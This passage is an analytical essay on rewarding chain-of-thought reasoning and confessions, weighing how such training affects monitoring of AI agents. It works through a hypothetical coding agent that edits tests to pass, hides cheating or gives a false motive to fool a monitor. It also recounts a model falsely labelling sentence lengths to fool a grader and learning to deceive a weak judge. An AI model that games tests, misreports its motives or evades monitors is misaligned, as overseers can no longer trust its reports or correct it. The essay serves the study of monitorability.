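Faithful-Agent, CORA and Alpamayo-R1 all use rewards computed from the text a model writes before it acts. Counterfactual Simulation Training also selects reasoning by how well it predicts the model's behaviour. If a developer treats this text as the private reasoning that monitors rely on, OpenAI's guideline would rule out using any of the four methods in reinforcement learning.

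However, a consistency reward affects the text differently from the penalty that Baker and colleagues used. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 for passing the test and a bonus of 0.2 if its stated intention matches its action. Editing the test openly earns 1.2, while editing it after promising to repair the code earns 1.0. The bonus gives the agent a reason to cheat openly rather than secretly, but no reason to repair the code instead.

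If the developer adds a penalty of 1 for text that reveals cheating, open cheating earns only 0.2, and hiding it again earns more. The agent could earn still more by writing "I will update the test to match the new behaviour." This collects the bonus because it describes the edit accurately, but it misstates the motive, and a monitor might accept the edit as legitimate work. Leaving out the penalty doesn't ensure candour either, because a model can also earn a consistency reward with vague or restated thoughts.

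As a compromise, developers can let the model reason privately and score only the short rationale it then writes for the user. This training doesn't directly push the private reasoning to look good, though it may do so indirectly. But the model may have chosen its action before writing the rationale, so editing the rationale might not change what it does. Developers are therefore less sure that the action depends on the rationale.

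How much the compromise matters depends on what the text is for. In a coding agent that could attack other systems, private reasoning may provide the earliest warning of an attack. In CoRAct, the text is a list of planned movements for a robot's gripper, and a supervisor loses little if training makes that list match the actual movement more closely.

### Rewarding reasoning that reveals the action

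Another approach is to let training shape the reasoning and try to make it more informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that optimisation need not cause obfuscation. It proposes rewarding $I(A;Z \mid X)$, which here measures how much the model's own reasoning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about its output $A$, given the input $X$. The same quantity limits how much a model can gain from reading annotated reasons.

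Suppose a reader who sees only the prompt estimates a 10% chance that the agent will edit the test, and a reader who also sees its reasoning estimates 80%. If the agent does edit the test, the attempt contributes $\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.08$ nats to the reward. If its reasoning had instead described a repair and lowered the estimate to 5%, the same edit would have contributed about −0.69 nats. The reward therefore favours reasoning that helps the reader predict the action, whether or not the action is good.

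The difficulty is that a monitor cares about a particular property $Y$ of the output, such as whether it involves cheating. The total information splits into two parts:

$$I(A;Z \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + I(A;Z \mid X,Y)$$

The monitor needs information about $Y$, but the reward also counts other information. An agent could therefore gain reward by describing the formatting of its edit in detail while saying less about whether it was cheating. The paper's guarantee that no property becomes harder to monitor assumes that training only adds relevant information to the reasoning and never removes any. Training that also penalizes admissions could easily violate this assumption.

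Some evidence suggests that the approach works. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which also optimises this quantity, reports that monitors became better at predicting safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The training improved models whose reasoning had not deteriorated beforehand, so it did more than repair damage. But a model could earn the reward by copying its intended output into its reasoning. This would warn a monitor about the output without explaining why the model chose it.

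### Scoring a confession separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another attempt to get honest reports from a model. The model completes its task and is then asked to write a confession that lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and describes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The coding agent could therefore cheat, earn the full reward for passing the test and earn a second reward for admitting that it cheated.

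In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" to persuade the grader, though the first has only 11. In its confession, it admits that it didn't meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess was 4.4%. Taken literally, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of its responses, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

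A more demanding experiment used a weak model to judge both the answer and the confession. The model being trained learned to write main answers that fooled the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and eventually reported nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that passes the judge. That is plausible for something anyone can verify, such as a word count, but less certain for a motive, because a false account of a motive may be just as easy to write as a true one and hard to disprove.

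OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. Most missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake, and an honesty reward can't make a model report an error it hasn't detected. The model also writes its confession after the answer, so confessing can't stop the agent from editing the test. In a confession, the model reports whether it followed its instructions, whereas a chain of thought can show how it came to break them.

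To avoid relying on a judge's opinion, a developer can reward only claims that a program can check, as in the chess experiment. A false claim then gets no reward, however convincing it sounds. For the coding agent, a program could compare the test file before and after the attempt and reject the statement "I left the test unchanged," but it couldn't check "I changed the test because it was out of date."
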